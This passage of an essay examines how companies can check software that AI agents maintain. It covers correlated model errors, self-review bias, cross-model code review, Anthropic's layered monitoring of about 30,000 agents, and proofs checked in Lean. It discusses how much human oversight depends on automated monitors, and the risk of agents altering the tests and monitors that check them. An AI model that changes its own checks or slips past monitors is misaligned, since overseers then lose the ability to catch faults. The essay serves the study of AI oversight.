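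Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that every agent had received. Using models from several companies doesn't prevent such failures if they all misread the same sentence. The models also aren't fully independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

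An independent check on an AI-maintained tool would therefore need more than a second model. People would have to write at least some of the tests from the original requirements, and the agents maintaining the tool must not have permission to change those tests. People could also keep an old, human-written compiler for Wheeler's test, which would take little work because the compiler doesn't have to be fast.

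### Whether models miss their own mistakes

Models sometimes rate their own work too highly. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated patches for SWE-bench tasks. When they did this in a new conversation, a working patch got a higher rating than a faulty one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 89 per cent when models rated a patch in the same reply in which they wrote it, mainly because they rated faulty patches too highly. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias appeared when the code was in one of the model's own replies, so a company can reduce it by giving the code to a new session, as Sumner did in the Bun port. The patches in this study must have been fairly easy to judge, since models did little better than guessing on Cuadron and Gupta's code.

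A new session doesn't remove blind spots that come from the model itself. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 116 programming problems. The reviewing model could rewrite a program but not run it. The table shows how many of the final programs were correct.

| Writer | No review | Review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
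| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Without review, Claude got ten problems wrong. When it reviewed its own work, it fixed three of those programs and broke three that had been right. GPT-5.5 did better when it reviewed its own work, but when it reviewed Claude's, it broke 13 correct programs and fixed only three. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often reject correct code.

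In this experiment, the reviewer's skill seems to matter more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. Claude greatly improved GPT-5.5's programs, but it did slightly better when it solved the problems from scratch. This is a problem for self-maintenance, because the company's best model will usually write the code, leaving no stronger model to review it.

Even so, a second model may notice different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by the other model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain could again have come from that model's skill at finding errors rather than from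 mixing models. The study is small, and some of its records are incomplete.

### How much people still see at Anthropic

Human review is now a bottleneck at Anthropic, and an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. It would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs got past the checks in place at the time, so the reviewer would have been a useful addition to those checks, but the estimate doesn't show how well it would work as a replacement. If engineers read less because Claude reads everything, Claude also has to catch the bugs that engineers used to find.

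Monitoring covers what agents do while they work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One monitor checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds. According to Mint, a second system reviews activity afterward for problems that develop gradually or involve several agents.

| Stage of monitoring | Published figure |
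|---|---|
| Decisions analysed in August | More than 1 billion |
| Decisions blocked | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged afterward for more automated review | About 100,000 a week |
| Cases sent to people | About 50 a week |

The first monitor therefore blocked at least 21,000 actions in the month. Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that it scans 50 to 100 million a week. People read about one in every one or two million. They could hardly read many more, so human oversight depends almost entirely on whether the automated stages choose the right 50 transcripts each week.

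The published figures can't show how well the monitor catches harmful actions. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the monitor misses most of what they try. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that companies report how many simulated attacks their systems send to human reviewers and how long detection takes. The existing figures are public only because Anthropic chose to release them. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on such voluntary releases.

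### Proofs that a computer can check

People would have less to read if agents had to prove that their code was correct. Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created the programming language Lean, points out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that nobody has formally verified the C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote. In Lean, people or AI systems can write both a program and a mathematical proof about it. A small program called a kernel checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Lean (2026) lists several separately written kernels and explains that disagreements between them expose bugs. Comparing kernels is close to Wheeler's idea, but more practical because kernels are small.

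A proof shows only that its theorem is true, so people still have to check that the theorem covers what they need. AI Engineer (2026) describes a project in which AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean in about a week. The theorem states that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, but only for data smaller than one gibibyte. Somebody has to notice limits like this and decide whether they matter. Reading a theorem is far less work than reading the 32,000 lines of proof, but it is hard to write any theorem that captures what a good training system or a fair grader should do.

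### The case for ordinary safeguards

People who are less worried think that normal engineering practices are enough to check these tools without anyone having to read every line of code. A company can release a change to a few users first, keep the old version ready, run tests that another team controls, and require a person's approval for risky steps.

Anthropic takes a similar view of approval in its study of how long agents work without interruption. It argues that making people approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits" (quoted in jc-aiwiki), and that it matters more that people can monitor agents effectively and step in. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain accountable for the software they release. Ghaffary reports a broader claim by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia that companies can pace AI development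 safely on their own.

Agents are also easier to monitor than people in some ways. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that they leave detailed logs, often including their written reasoning. It adds that a company can monitor them constantly, which human employees would not accept. Engineers who no longer write routine code could spend the time this frees on oversight, although their employers may prefer them to work on new capabilities.

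Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in an agent's own harness that got past reviews by people and by AI, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A change released on 26 March 2026 was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. Instead, the harness kept clearing it for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April after users complained. Claude Opus 4.7 later found it when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

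On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude's answers shorter. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction after four days. It has since promised broader tests, more gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that might make the model less capable.

The company could undo both faults within days once it knew the cause. This supports the case for ordinary safeguards, as does the newer model's success in finding the first bug. But both faults got past the checks before release, and user complaints prompted the investigation. A fault in a monitor or a grader may not affect any user directly, so nobody would complain. Rollback is also less useful once the damage has spread, for example if a company has used a faulty grader to train a model and then used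 that model to build other tools.

Human approval would therefore be most useful for changes to the tests, monitors and release systems. People can't read everything that 30,000 agents write, but these systems are a much smaller part of the toolchain, and a company could bar agents from changing them. Engineers would then have to maintain these systems themselves, and they would improve more slowly than the software they check.
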